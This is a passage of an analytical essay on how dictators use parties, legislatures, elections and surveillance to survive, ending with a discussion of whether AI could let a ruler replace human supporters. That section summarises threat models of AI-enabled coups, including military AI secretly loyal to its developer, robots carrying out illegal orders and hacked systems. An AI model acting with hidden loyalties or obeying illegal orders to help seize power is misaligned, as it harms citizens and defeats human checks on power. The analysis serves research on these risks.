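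Their main example is a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably identify at least nine of the ten. But it will also wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The police can investigate all of them, at great cost, or ignore most of the alarms.

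Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because the result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Accuracy | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | About 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | About 100 | 1 in 11 |

A police force could easily investigate 110 people. It could also run a second check on the 10,000 people from the first scan. If the second check were also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about 100 harmless people would remain. In practice the mistakes would often be related, for example if both checks relied on the same phone records. But AI can gather further evidence on each suspect much more cheaply than human investigators can. False alarms also do the government less harm if they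 lead to a warning or a travel ban instead of an arrest.

Their other two reasons are more convincing. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, so its past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy. Officials may also manipulate the data. In 2022, customers of failing rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel to protest about their frozen savings. China was using phone passes called health codes to control the spread of covid, and local officials reportedly stopped the customers by turning their codes red. A better algorithm would not have prevented this, because the officials deliberately entered false information.

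It is also hard to know how accurate such a system is. If the police arrest someone it has flagged, nobody can find out whether that person would have organised a protest. The government may then count every arrest as a success, including mistaken ones.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite the protests of November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose covid restrictions. The police detained some of the protesters, but the government lifted many of the restrictions within weeks, though it also had economic reasons to do so. The episode shows that surveillance could not prevent a widespread protest. It is weak evidence about false alarms, since people resented the lockdowns even when the health codes were correct.

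### Cameras and force in Iran

Iran is the clearest recent case of surveillance failing to prevent an uprising. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair. Many women continued to break it. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The government put the protests down with live ammunition and help from foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian say more than 30,000 people may have died.

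Iran's regime survived because of force, not cameras. The government needed armed men who were willing to shoot at crowds, since knowing who the protesters were would not have cleared the streets. But Iran is weaker evidence that better AI could not have helped, because the cameras that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe enforced a dress code and were not meant to predict an uprising. Iran's elections for president and parliament, in which the authorities vet the candidates, did not prevent the uprising either.

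Surveillance has not ended protest in China. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded more of them as digital control has grown. People still protest over unpaid wages and seized land despite online censorship. This is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest, since there might have been more protests without it. Carrozza and colleagues add that the party still relies on neighbourhood committees and local officials to keep control.

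### What an election tells the opposition

Surveillance gives the government information about individuals, whereas a secret ballot shows only how many people in a district oppose it. A ruler can sometimes combine the two, and Xu gives an example from Venezuela. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed the list to officials. The earnings of people on the list fell by about 5 percent.

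But an election also gives information to the opposition, which secret surveillance does not. Gehlbach and colleagues show why this can help a ruler. In their model, opponents challenge the ruler unless they think he is probably popular. In the earlier example of heavy repression, there is a 43 percent chance that a ruler who is cheered is popular. Suppose opponents challenge him unless this chance is at least 60 percent. They will then challenge him, and if he does not mobilise his security forces, he survives only if he really is popular, so his chance of survival is 43 percent.

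Now suppose he holds an election that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one wins 49 percent of the time. He might arrange this by banning some rivals and letting others run. His chance of winning is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.49 = 0.71.

If he wins, the chance that he is popular rises to 0.43 / 0.71, or about 60 percent, which is just enough to deter a challenge. More fraud would make him more likely to win, but winning would be weaker evidence that he is popular. The election reveals discontent in a controlled way, because an unpopular ruler loses only about half the time. The ruler has raised his chance of survival from 43 to 71 percent without mobilising anyone.

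Perfect surveillance would tell him whether he was popular, but he could not prove it to his opponents, who would have no reason to believe his account of his own secret files. It would, however, let him mobilise his forces only when he was unpopular. Suppose that mobilising reduces the value of holding power by 30 percent. On average he then keeps 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.7, or 83 percent, of that value, compared with the 71 percent he can expect from the election. If mobilising reduces the value by 60 percent, he keeps only 66 percent on average, and the election is better. In this example, surveillance is a good substitute for an election only if mobilising takes away a fairly small share of the value of power.

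A ruler may also want both elections and repression. Gehlbach and colleagues find that elections can lead to more repression, because a ruler who can convince opponents by winning has less to fear from the silence that repression creates. But when a repressive apparatus is very easy to build, a ruler who can hold such elections may repress less than one who cannot.

All this requires opponents to believe that the ruler could have lost. China's elections do not meet this condition, because no opposition party can contest them. The Chinese evidence therefore cannot show whether a ruler who now depends on partly competitive elections would give them up for better surveillance.

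## What the cases share, and what comparing all dictatorships shows

A ruler can use surveillance to identify opponents, but not to offer an ally a career or persuade a foreign donor to resume aid. Parties, legislatures and elections have served both of these purposes, though most of them also caused their rulers trouble.

| Case | Institution | Main purpose | Audience | What went wrong for the ruler |
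|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, East Germany | Single-list elections | Hide discontent, exercise the party | Citizens | New rules and vote monitoring exposed discontent in 1989 |
| Mexico | Ruling party, multiparty elections | Make promised careers credible | Party politicians | Insiders left and became serious rivals |
| Jordan, Egypt | Parliamentary seats | Reward supporters | Tribes, business people | In Egypt, seats did not keep the army loyal |
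| China | People's congresses | Collect complaints, let agencies bargain | Officials, business people | Little so far, but deputies avoid political reform |
| Vietnam | National Assembly | Hear advice, direct blame | Party leaders, the public | Delegates rejected a major project |
| Serbia, Ukraine, Belarus | Multiparty elections | Deter challengers | Citizens, officials | Fraud set off mass protests |
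| Benin, Kenya | Multiparty elections | Satisfy donors | Foreign governments | Kérékou lost at once, Moi's party in 2002 |
| Kuwait, Qatar, Sahel | Parliament, elections, parties | Win support at home and abroad | Citizens, foreign governments | Kuwait's parliament constrained the emir |
| China | Digital surveillance | Identify opponents | The security forces | Fearful people hide their views |

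The institutions were useful to rulers because they gave other people things such as posts, a chance to speak or a say in who governed. Those people could often use what they were given against the ruler. Mexican politicians built followings inside the PRI and took them with them when they left. Kuwait's rulers accepted a parliament to win their citizens' support, and its members later brought down ministers.

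The cases differ most in whether the people inside the institution had any power of their own. Jordan's deputies needed the government's goodwill to help their voters, so they hardly constrained the king. PRI politicians and Kuwaiti MPs could hurt the ruler, which made the bargain more believable but also less favorable to him. In some cases the institution offered little to the group that decided the ruler's fate. Mubarak gave business people seats, but the army let him fall, and Milošević's police stood aside after he had been late paying state wages.

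Cases like these can show how an institution helps a ruler, but not how often, because scholars tend to study countries where the institutions clearly mattered. Estimating how much institutions usually help requires data on all dictatorships, including those where a parliament made no difference.

### Which regimes last longest

Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, studied 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries that existed at some point between 1946 and 1998. She left out monarchies and regimes that lasted less than three years. She classified the others by who controlled posts and policy: a group of officers, a party, or one leader whom neither the army nor a party could restrain. She called the last type *personalist*. Some regimes were mixtures, but the differences between the pure types were large:

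| Type of regime | Average length, if it had ended | Still in power in 1998 | Average chance of ending within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 11% | 35% |
| Personalist | 15.1 years | 16% | 20% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 50% | 8% |

If these five-year rates stayed constant, a single-party regime would have a 72 percent chance of lasting twenty years, a personalist one 41 percent and a military one 18 percent.

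Geddes explains the gap by what members of each ruling group would lose by splitting. In her illustration, officers who prefer to stay out of politics value a united army in the barracks at 5 and a united army in government at 4, while officers who want power reverse the two values. This one-point difference is small compared with the −20 that a minority gets if it attempts a coup alone and fails. Officers therefore care more about staying together than about governing, and if rivalry threatens to divide the army, most would rather return to the barracks, where they still have careers.

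Unlike military officers, party politicians can't return to the barracks when they leave government. In Geddes's example, when the factions share office, the leader's faction gets a payoff of 10 and a rival faction gets 8. If the leader excludes the rivals, his faction gets 9 and they get 3, so both are worse off. But a rival faction that wins office after the ruling party has fallen gets 5, more than the 3 it gets when excluded. This fits the Mexican splits, in which politicians left after the party had passed over their candidate.

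Economic data support the argument, though the numbers are only illustrative. In the year before a military regime ended, income per person grew by 0.4 percent on average. It shrank by 0.5 percent before a personalist regime ended and by about 4 percent before a single-party regime ended. Single-party regimes apparently survived economic trouble that would have divided a ruling army.

Geddes's classification may exaggerate the differences between regime types, however. If a regime changed over time, she classified it by its later form, which was usually more stable. A general who lasted long enough to build a strong party could therefore count as the head of a party regime, while one overthrown before he could do so counted as a military ruler. The average length of single-party regimes is also based only on the 17 that had ended.

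### Rulers with enough institutions

A regime can survive while its leaders remove one another, so *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (Gandhi and Przeworski, 2007) studies individual rulers. It covers 3,518 yearly observations of dictatorships in 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. Gandhi and Przeworski scored each year 0 if no parties sat in a legislature, 1 if there was a single party, and 2 if the legislature had more than one independent party.

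They used their theory of co-optation to predict each score from the ruler's circumstances, including mineral exports, the institutions he had inherited, how often the country had changed leaders before him and how many other countries were democracies. The predictions were right in 63 percent of the years. They then compared the institutions each ruler had with those the theory predicted he would need.

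Rulers with at least the predicted level stayed in power for 8.4 years on average, while the 79 rulers with less lasted 3.3 years. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison may have a more serious problem than chance.

Some rulers may have had few institutions because they fell quickly, not the other way round. A general who loses power eighteen months after taking it has little time to open a parliament. Gandhi and Przeworski scored the 260 yearly observations with several parties but no legislature as 0, and most of these came from periods of transition. Their predictions also rely on what rulers inherited, so a ruler who had closed an inherited parliament could easily count as having too few institutions. Many such rulers had probably just staged a coup and were in danger anyway.

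The results also do not fully match the theory. Rulers with more institutions than predicted lasted longest, 9.4 years, compared with 6.9 for those with exactly the predicted level. Gandhi and Przeworski suggest that these rulers needed more cooperation or were especially cautious. But they may also have been secure enough to allow parties that a weaker ruler would have feared.

Among rulers who matched the prediction, those with a single party lasted 9.1 years, compared with 6.3 for those with no parties and 5.3 for those with several. Under the theory, these groups should last about equally long. Communism does not explain why single-party rulers lasted longer, because those in non-communist states lasted just as long as those in communist ones. A single party might help by reaching into trade unions and sports clubs, by intimidating people or by settling disputes within the elite, but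 Gandhi and Przeworski could not tell which of these explains the difference.

Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, also find that regimes with parties and legislatures last longer and are better able to survive an unconstitutional change of leader. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, which covers 108 countries from 1946 to 2002, distinguishes between the ways a regime can end. It finds that regimes with legislatures were less likely to be replaced by another dictatorship, and that regimes with parties were more likely to give way to democracy. A party may therefore be worth more to its members than to the ruler, because it can compete for office after he has gone, as the PRI did.

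### Do strong rulers simply choose institutions?

Pepinsky (2013) objects to this whole line of research in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, which reviews two bodies of theory that imply institutions in dictatorships merely reflect deeper political and economic relations. If so, the same conditions could produce both a parliament and a long rule, even if the parliament did nothing to prolong that rule.

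A made-up example shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose 100 strong rulers stay in power for 12 years on average, and 100 weak ones for 4. Institutions don't affect how long anyone lasts, but 80 of the strong rulers have them and only 30 of the weak ones do. Rulers with institutions then last 9.8 years on average, and those without them 5.8. A researcher who could not observe strength would conclude that institutions add four years, which is not far from the gap Gandhi and Przeworski found.

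This problem becomes more serious the better a theory explains why rulers adopt institutions. In Boix and Svolik's model, for example, rulers drop a council or legislature once their allies can no longer threaten them. Kuwait's emir closed parliament when few people could resist him. If he now stays in power for decades, his long rule will not prove that parliament was useless to earlier emirs, who were weaker.

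To isolate the effect of an institution, researchers would need it to appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the ruler's strength. Researchers in Vietnam could randomly choose which delegates received a letter, but nobody can randomly assign parliaments. Knutsen and colleagues came closest by using the timing of neighbouring countries' elections. Parliaments inherited from colonial powers don't solve the problem, because rulers can close them, and those that survive are the ones rulers chose to keep.

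Institutions may still have an effect. A ruler who gained nothing from a parliament would have little reason to put up with one, unless closing it would cause trouble too. Pepinsky (2014), in *Authoritarianism*, accepts that both approaches are useful. Comparing institutions across countries can show which features of a regime are incidental. But the same kind of legislature can do very different things in different regimes, so finding out what one does takes close study of the conflicts in that country.

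### Tanzania, Guinea and the question of who comes next

After independence, Tanzania and Guinea had much the same institutions. Each had a single ruling party, an assembly that met regularly and elections at set intervals. Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, retired in 1985 and handed power to his chosen successor, and his party still governs. Guinea's first president, Sékou Touré, died in 1984 after flying to the United States for emergency heart surgery. Before the elite settled on a successor, the army seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution.

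Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship*, attributes the difference to rules and posts that gave some power to people other than the president. Tanzania's constitution limits presidents to two terms and makes the vice president the successor if the president dies. Presidents have seldom changed their vice presidents, so everyone has known who would take over. Guinea's constitution had no term limits and no clear rule of succession. Touré had no defence minister for more than half his time in office, and those he appointed lasted less than three years on average.

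A defence minister or vice president who stays in office can build a following. Other members of the elite also know whom to rally around if the president breaks his promises, so they can act together more easily. Meng argues that an institution constrains a ruler only if it shifts power in this way. The rule on succession mattered again in Tanzania in March 2021, when President John Magufuli died and Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan took office within two days.

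Meng doubts that parties and legislatures alone can explain which regimes last, because nearly all dictatorships have them. Between 1946 and 2008, dictators had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time. (Her later work with Paine and Powell gives 68 percent for parties, presumably because the definitions differ.) Yet 44 percent of leadership changes were not peaceful. By Svolik's count, which Gehlbach and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of leadership changes broke official rules or established conventions.

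Most ruling parties are also weak. *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (Meng 2019) found that most did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader, including many in regimes that other scholars had classified as single-party. The long average life of party regimes may therefore be largely due to a minority of strong parties like Mexico's PRI. But survival is an awkward measure of strength, because if a party counts as strong only once it has outlived its founder, its strength cannot explain why it survived. *Survival Through Strength* (2020) argues that scholars had asserted that parties were strong without testing it, and proposes a measure of strength separate from survival.

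Rulers have good reason to avoid naming a successor. Egorov and Sonin explain in *Authoritarian Institutions* (2024) that a successor in a dictatorship may have great power over the former ruler's fate, so the ruler needs someone loyal. But having no successor also threatens the regime. They think a well-established party can solve this problem, and cite the PRI from 1930 to 1994 and the Chinese Communist Party from 1976 to 2019. The Chinese example is also a reason for caution about Meng's argument, since the limit on presidential terms did not bind Xi.

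Pepinsky's objection also applies to succession rules. Nyerere may have accepted limits because his party was already strong enough to demand them, in which case the party's strength explains the regime's survival. But if mainly weak rulers have to give others powerful posts, simply comparing regimes with and without such posts would understate how much the posts help a regime survive. Comparing Tanzania and Guinea cannot settle this, because they differed in many ways besides their constitutions.

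### Coups by insiders and outsiders

Even where institutions help, they may protect a ruler from only some enemies. In *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*, Sudduth summarises her study with Nam Kyu Kim of coups between 1946 and 2010. They distinguish *reshuffling coups*, in which members of the ruling elite replace the leader but keep the regime, from *regime-changing coups*, which bring in a new elite and new rules. Argentina had reshuffling coups in the early 1970s, when one junta leader replaced another. The officers who overthrew Libya's king in 1969 carried out a regime-changing coup.

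Sudduth and Kim found that ruling parties and legislatures reduced reshuffling coups but had no meaningful effect on regime-changing coups, which made up more than 62 percent of all coups. They could rule out all but negligible effects on regime-changing coups, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect.

Suppose that without institutions a group of dictators would face 100 coups, 62 of them regime-changing, and that parties and legislatures prevent half of the other 38 but none of the regime-changing ones. The dictators would still face 81 coups. This protection is useful because a ruler loses office whichever kind of coup succeeds, but it is much smaller than you would expect if you looked only at plots within the ruling elite.

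Sudduth attributes the difference to what plotters want. Insiders who think the leader is cheating them can use a party or legislature to watch him, act together and demand a larger share, so they have less need for a coup. Officers who want to abolish the regime cannot do that through its institutions, and often have no place in them. A party can bring supporters onto the streets against such a coup, but shutting people out of the party can also make them angrier. Sudduth thinks these effects roughly cancel out.

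This fits Mexico, where generals stopped revolting over the succession after the party gave politicians a reason to wait. It also suggests why the different statistics need not conflict. Parties can lengthen the rule of individual dictators by deterring their colleagues while doing little to stop outsiders. But Geddes's results concern whole regimes, which a strong party with real control over careers may protect in a way that the average party does not.

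### A model of strength and popularity

The statistics treat elections in different countries as roughly the same. Leventoğlu and colleagues instead use one model to derive the five purposes that other scholars had proposed separately, from gathering information to peaceful exit. The model has a ruler, an elite that can stage a coup and citizens who can revolt. As in their argument about fraud in Mexico, only the ruler knows his coercive strength, and nobody knows his popularity until an election reveals it. Coups and revolts are more likely to succeed against a ruler who is weak or unpopular.

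The ruler must offer the elite and the citizens enough to prevent a coup or revolt, or else accept the risk of one. How much is enough depends on what they believe about him, which may be wrong. His decision about elections therefore depends on shared beliefs as well as on his actual strength:

| What people believe | What the ruler does | What an election is for | Example given |
|---|---|---|---|
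| Strong and popular | Holds an election or not, whatever his real strength | Measuring support | Singapore (elections), Brunei (none) |
| Strong but unpopular | Always holds one. A strong ruler falsifies a defeat, while a weak one concedes more or steps down | Private information, sometimes exit | Mexico |
| Weak but popular | Holds an honest one only if he is really strong | Signalling strength | Soviet Union, 1989 |
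| Weak and unpopular | Holds none. A strong ruler shares less and risks revolt, while a weak one shares more | No election | Romania in the 1980s |

Power-sharing and co-optation are possible in every row, with or without elections. An election only helps the ruler judge how much he needs to offer. In Singapore, the ruling party's vote fell to 60 percent in 2011, the lowest since independence. The party then changed some policies and won 69.9 percent in 2015.

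A ruler whom people believe to be strong and popular can still gain by not holding an election. Suppose people think there is an 80 percent chance that he is popular. A revolt succeeds 10 percent of the time against a popular ruler and 60 percent of the time against an unpopular one. Citizens gain 100 if a revolt succeeds, and they lose 30 by revolting whether or not it does. Without an election, they put the chance of success at 20 percent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60). Their expected gain of 20 is less than the 30 they would lose, so the ruler need not offer them anything. An honest election has a one in five chance of showing that he is unpopular. A revolt would then be worth 60 − 30 = 30 to the citizens, and he would have to offer them that much to prevent it. Holding the election therefore means giving up 6 on average (0.2 × 30).

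If revolting costs only 5, the election makes no difference on average. The ruler must offer 20 − 5 = 15 without an election, and with one he must offer 5 if he is popular and 55 if he is not, which also averages 15. Uncertainty saves the ruler money only if people would not revolt against a ruler they knew to be popular. Leventoğlu and colleagues think this may explain why Brunei's sultan, who is rich in oil and controls the army, holds no national elections. Qatar's emir may be in a similar position.

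Elections help a ruler most when people think he is strong but unpopular. Suppose they believe there is a 70 percent chance that he is strong and a 30 percent chance that he is popular, and that the two are unrelated. There is then a 21 percent chance that he is both weak and unpopular. Such a ruler does not claim victory, so people can rule this out if he does. The chance that he is strong then rises from 70 to 89 percent, while the chance that he is popular rises from 30 to only 38 percent. The announcement makes a revolt look less promising, even though people know the count may be false.

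Belarus in 2020 fits this row, since Lukashenka claimed a victory that many people disbelieved and was strong enough to survive the protests. Serbia in 2000 fits less well, because Milošević turned out to be weak and unpopular, and in the model such a ruler does not falsify the result. He may have misjudged the loyalty of his police, but in the model rulers know their own strength.

The Soviet example is doubtful too. Gorbachev did not face ordinary voters in 1989, because he took one of the seats reserved for the Communist Party. The election was at best an indirect test of his popularity. Leventoğlu and colleagues also write as if the Soviet Union before 1989 and Romania under Ceauşescu held no elections, although both regularly held votes that the ruling party could not lose. Leaving out such votes fits the model's assumption that elections reveal something about the ruler's popularity,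 but the model then cannot explain why communist parties put so much effort into them. It also covers only elections for head of state, not the parliaments of Jordan or Kuwait.

Still, the model gives a reason to distrust averages across all dictatorships. If people think rulers are weak but popular, only the strong rulers hold elections, and strong rulers offer citizens less and so risk more unrest. A researcher comparing them with the weak rulers would find more unrest where there are elections. If people think rulers are strong but unpopular, all rulers hold elections, so there are none without elections to compare them with. An average across all dictatorships mixes these situations, so it could change when people's beliefs about their rulers change, even if elections work as before.

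## Would a ruler with AI keep these institutions?

Nearly every explanation of parties, parliaments and elections under dictatorship, including the model by Leventoğlu and colleagues, assumes that a ruler has to worry about people who might refuse to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this worry by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers even dictators now depend on.

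No ruler has yet replaced the people they depend on with AI, so nobody can observe which institutions would survive that change. The closest evidence is about rulers who came to depend less on people through other means, such as oil or surveillance. The rest is inference from theories about human allies, which may not hold for machines.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak an order or ignore it, and workers can strike. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed only the ruler, he could ignore strikes and replace disobedient officials, and later even the allies who had helped him take power.

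The AI systems Forethought describes would be better than the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that do soldiers' work. The ruler would not need to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that experts disagreed widely about when such AI might arrive, but that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

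Automating work would also change a ruler's income. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens' wages would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, much as oil revenue can make a government less accountable. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and concludes that automating work threatens them more than automating armies does.

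Gandhi and Przeworski's theory implies that automating factories would affect a dictatorship differently from automating the army. A dictator who automated only the factories could concede less on policy, but would still have to pay people off.

### Selectorate theory

*Selectorate theory* describes what happens when a ruler needs fewer supporters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the *selectorate* as everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters, and the *winning coalition* as the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the whole selectorate was 197 barons and the pope.

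Rulers can reward supporters with private benefits, such as contracts or protection from the law, or with public ones, such as hospitals, which everybody can use. Suppose a hospital costs 100 and is worth 1 to each person. A ruler with ten supporters pleases them more by giving them 10 each in cash. A ruler with a thousand supporters could give them only 0.1 each, so the hospital is better value. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found a similar pattern among districts. Districts where the president needed a smaller coalition got more maize vouchers and road construction, which the paper classes as private goods, while those where he needed a larger one got better access to health care and electricity.

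The price of loyalty also depends on how easily a supporter could lose his place under a new ruler. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 a year to spend on private benefits and needs ten supporters out of a hundred possible ones. A rival can promise the ten defectors everything in his first year, or 100 each. But once in office he can pick any ten of the hundred, so each defector has only a one in ten chance of keeping his place. If supporters consider only this year and next, and any established ruler pays each supporter *x* a year, the present ruler must offer enough that

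2*x* = 100 + 0.1*x*.

This makes *x* about 53, so the ruler pays out 526 and keeps 474. Other numbers of supporters and possible replacements give different results:

| Supporters needed | People in the selectorate | Each supporter gets | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 474 |
| 10 | 20 | 67 | 333 |
| 2 | 100 | 253 | 495 |
| 2 | 4 | 333 | 333 |

A ruler who replaces eight of his ten supporters with machines saves little, because a rival also needs to bribe only two people and can offer each more. If the two must come from a group of four qualified engineers, the ruler is worse off than with ten ordinary supporters. This assumes that a rival could take over the machines. If the machines obeyed only the present ruler, a rival would have much less to offer, and the ruler could pay his remaining supporters little.

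Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that rulers who want only to stay in office prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. They can get both by holding rigged elections in which everyone may vote. In the Soviet Union, almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leaders could easily replace a disloyal official. AI would weaken this reason for elections if a machine could replace the official instead.

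The theory also gives some support to the comparison with oil. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) found that governments facing a threat of revolution tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had income from natural resources or foreign aid, and to provide more public goods and become more democratic if they did not. Public goods here include freedom of assembly and information, which make workers more productive but also help rebels to organise. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, a ruler who lived off AI companies could restrict these freedoms and lose less revenue.

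### The people who run the machines

One reply to Forethought is that a ruler with AI would still depend on people, but different ones. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* shares Forethought's worry, but points out that automated forces still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation. It suggests asking how many people must cooperate for a government to use force. A commenter on another essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, imagines a state built around tens or hundreds of technology leaders and several thousand or more highly skilled engineers. These numbers are guesses, but they are far smaller than the number of people in an army and a civil service.

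A small group is easier to watch and pay, but its members can also conspire more easily. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes how dictators often choose loyalty over competence, since a capable subordinate is more likely to betray them. A ruler can survive an incompetent minister of culture for years, but he needs competent engineers because his automated police may stop working within days without them.

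New experts may also strengthen a ruler against his older allies. Kaire (2026) notes in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that Xi has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees China's science and technology, and that the state has promoted AI firms aligned with his priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If these firms produce an elite that owes its success to the leader, he will depend less on the established one. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this has gone.

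Other commenters on the essay about riflemen argued over whether robots could hold territory. One thought that no number of robots could protect mines from a hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants, so he would still need people to accept his rule. The essay's defender replied that popular consent matters less once an economy runs on raw materials and robots. They disagree partly about how much violence a ruler would be willing to use, which better technology does not settle.

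AI systems might not be loyal to the ruler either. Forethought does not expect them to obey leaders unconditionally by default, since there will probably be pressure to make them follow the law. In one of its scenarios, developers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances. In other circumstances they might refuse. A developer could also make the systems secretly loyal to himself, and a hostile group might hack them.

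Dictators have always had to worry that a general was only pretending to be loyal, but because generals differ, some usually stay loyal when others rebel. Thousands of machines running the same software could all turn against a dictator at once. Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several suppliers and to let no single person command enough of it for a coup. A cautious dictator might also use several suppliers to protect himself, but he would then have several groups of people to satisfy again.

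### Power-sharing would weaken first

Power-sharing depends most directly on the ruler's fear of other people, so it should be the first purpose to suffer. Meng and colleagues set out three conditions for a ruler to share power:

- The other side must be able to punish a ruler who refuses.
- If the ruler does share power, the other side must be willing to leave him alone.
- The ruler must prefer sharing, with all that it costs him, to taking his chances.

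AI would affect the first condition by making rebellions less likely to succeed. In the example used for Mexico, a ruler who cheats his allies in a good year keeps 80 if he survives, compared with 60 if he is honest. When half of rebellions succeed, he expects to keep only 80 × 0.5 = 40 by cheating, so he does better by being honest. If AI lowers the success rate to 20 percent, he expects to keep 80 × 0.8 = 64, and a council that exposes cheating no longer deters him.

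In Boix and Svolik's full model, where the ruler also cares about future income, power-sharing becomes difficult but not impossible. To share power, he must value next year's income at some minimum fraction of this year's. That minimum rises from 0.73 to 0.87 without a council and from 0.66 to 0.83 with one. So fewer rulers are patient enough to share power, and fewer would share it only if there were a council.

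The allies could also settle for less. Suppose the ruler can still cheat only by falsely reporting a bad year. If coups succeed 20 percent of the time, the largest share the allies could enforce is a third. An honest ruler would then keep 67 in a good year, while a dishonest one would keep 83 if he survived, which also averages 67 after accounting for the risk of a coup. This suggests that AI would reduce the allies' share before ending the bargain. The arithmetic follows from the model, but the fall in the success rate from 50 to 20 percent is an assumption, since nobody has measured how AI affects the success of coups.

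People can also punish a ruler by leaving or by taking their money elsewhere. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that the rule of law is better enforced in parts of China where foreign investors dominate, because they can move their assets more easily than Chinese investors can. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks digital know-how can be used almost anywhere and is hard to control across borders. AI engineers might therefore win reliable contracts and fair courts even as generals lose their influence. But a ruler can stop engineers from leaving by confiscating their passports, and data centres are hard to move abroad.

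AI could also undermine the second condition, because software may make it easier for allies to overthrow the ruler. A general who commands one division cannot easily take over the other nine, but an engineer with access to the software that all ten use might be able to. The ruler would then have good reason not to share control with anyone.

The third condition can fail even when sharing power would keep the ruler safe. Meng and colleagues describe a model by Paine in which a ruler cares about his income as well as his survival. He may refuse to share power even though this will eventually lead to a revolt, because the revolt is far off and he can enjoy the money until then. If AI makes a revolt less likely in any given year, we should expect more rulers to refuse.

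### The danger of replacing allies

A ruler cannot replace everyone with machines in one day, and people who expect to lose their power have a reason to use it first. Suppose an officer gets 10 a year from his post, and a successful coup would be worth 120 to him. If coups succeed half the time, attempting one is worth 60 on average, leaving aside the punishment for failure. He stays loyal if he expects to keep his post for ten years, because the post is then worth 100. If he expects a machine to replace him in two years, the post is worth only 20, and he gains more by rebelling now.

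The ruler could promise to keep the officer on, but the officer knows he will not be able to enforce the promise once the machines work. Meng and colleagues describe a similar problem for elites who hand power to voters under a constitution that protects the elites' privileges. The constitution is safe while the elites can still threaten a coup, but they may lose that ability after many years out of power.

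A ruler who understood this would have reason to automate gradually, to hide what the systems could do, or to start with jobs whose holders could not stage a coup. He might also share more power for a while to calm the officers, so parties and councils could become more important just before they declined. None of this has happened yet, but there is some historical support for the idea that rulers share power when they fear a coup. Meng and colleagues cite Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, who came to office without broad support and had to share power to avoid being overthrown.

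### Co-optation and information

AI should make co-optation cheaper. Surveillance can help a ruler find the people most worth paying and withhold benefits from his critics, and automated police make the people he doesn't pay less dangerous. Xu's evidence from China supports only part of this, because it is stronger on arrests than on spending.

During the transition, however, the ruler would have more people to co-opt. Officers and officials who lost their work to machines would still have friends in the army and know how the government operates. A seat in parliament would suit a retired general because it offers a salary, status and perhaps immunity without command of any troops. Jordan's deputies show that people will compete for such a seat even when it brings little influence over policy.

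Rulers can also compensate insiders in ways that hurt everyone else. Kaire studied dictators who opened their economies to trade and private business, which threatened the influence of party officials and officers. About half the autocracies that did so became more repressive. He argues that leaders with strong elites cracked down on the opposition to reassure these insiders. Mexican presidents, for example, repressed opponents they had long tolerated, as compensation to the party elite for accepting reforms. Kaire expects something similar with AI, but his evidence is about economic reform.

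After the transition, a former general's seat would be only a gift. Once the general's old contacts had retired, the ruler could take it back and the general could not prevent it. The practice of co-opting people with seats could therefore last a generation and then disappear without any change in the law.

AI can replace only part of the information that institutions provide. It can read every petition, follow known opponents and compare districts far faster than officials can. But it cannot report what people are too frightened to say or write. A deputy who knows a district can explain why people there are angry and suggest a remedy they would accept.

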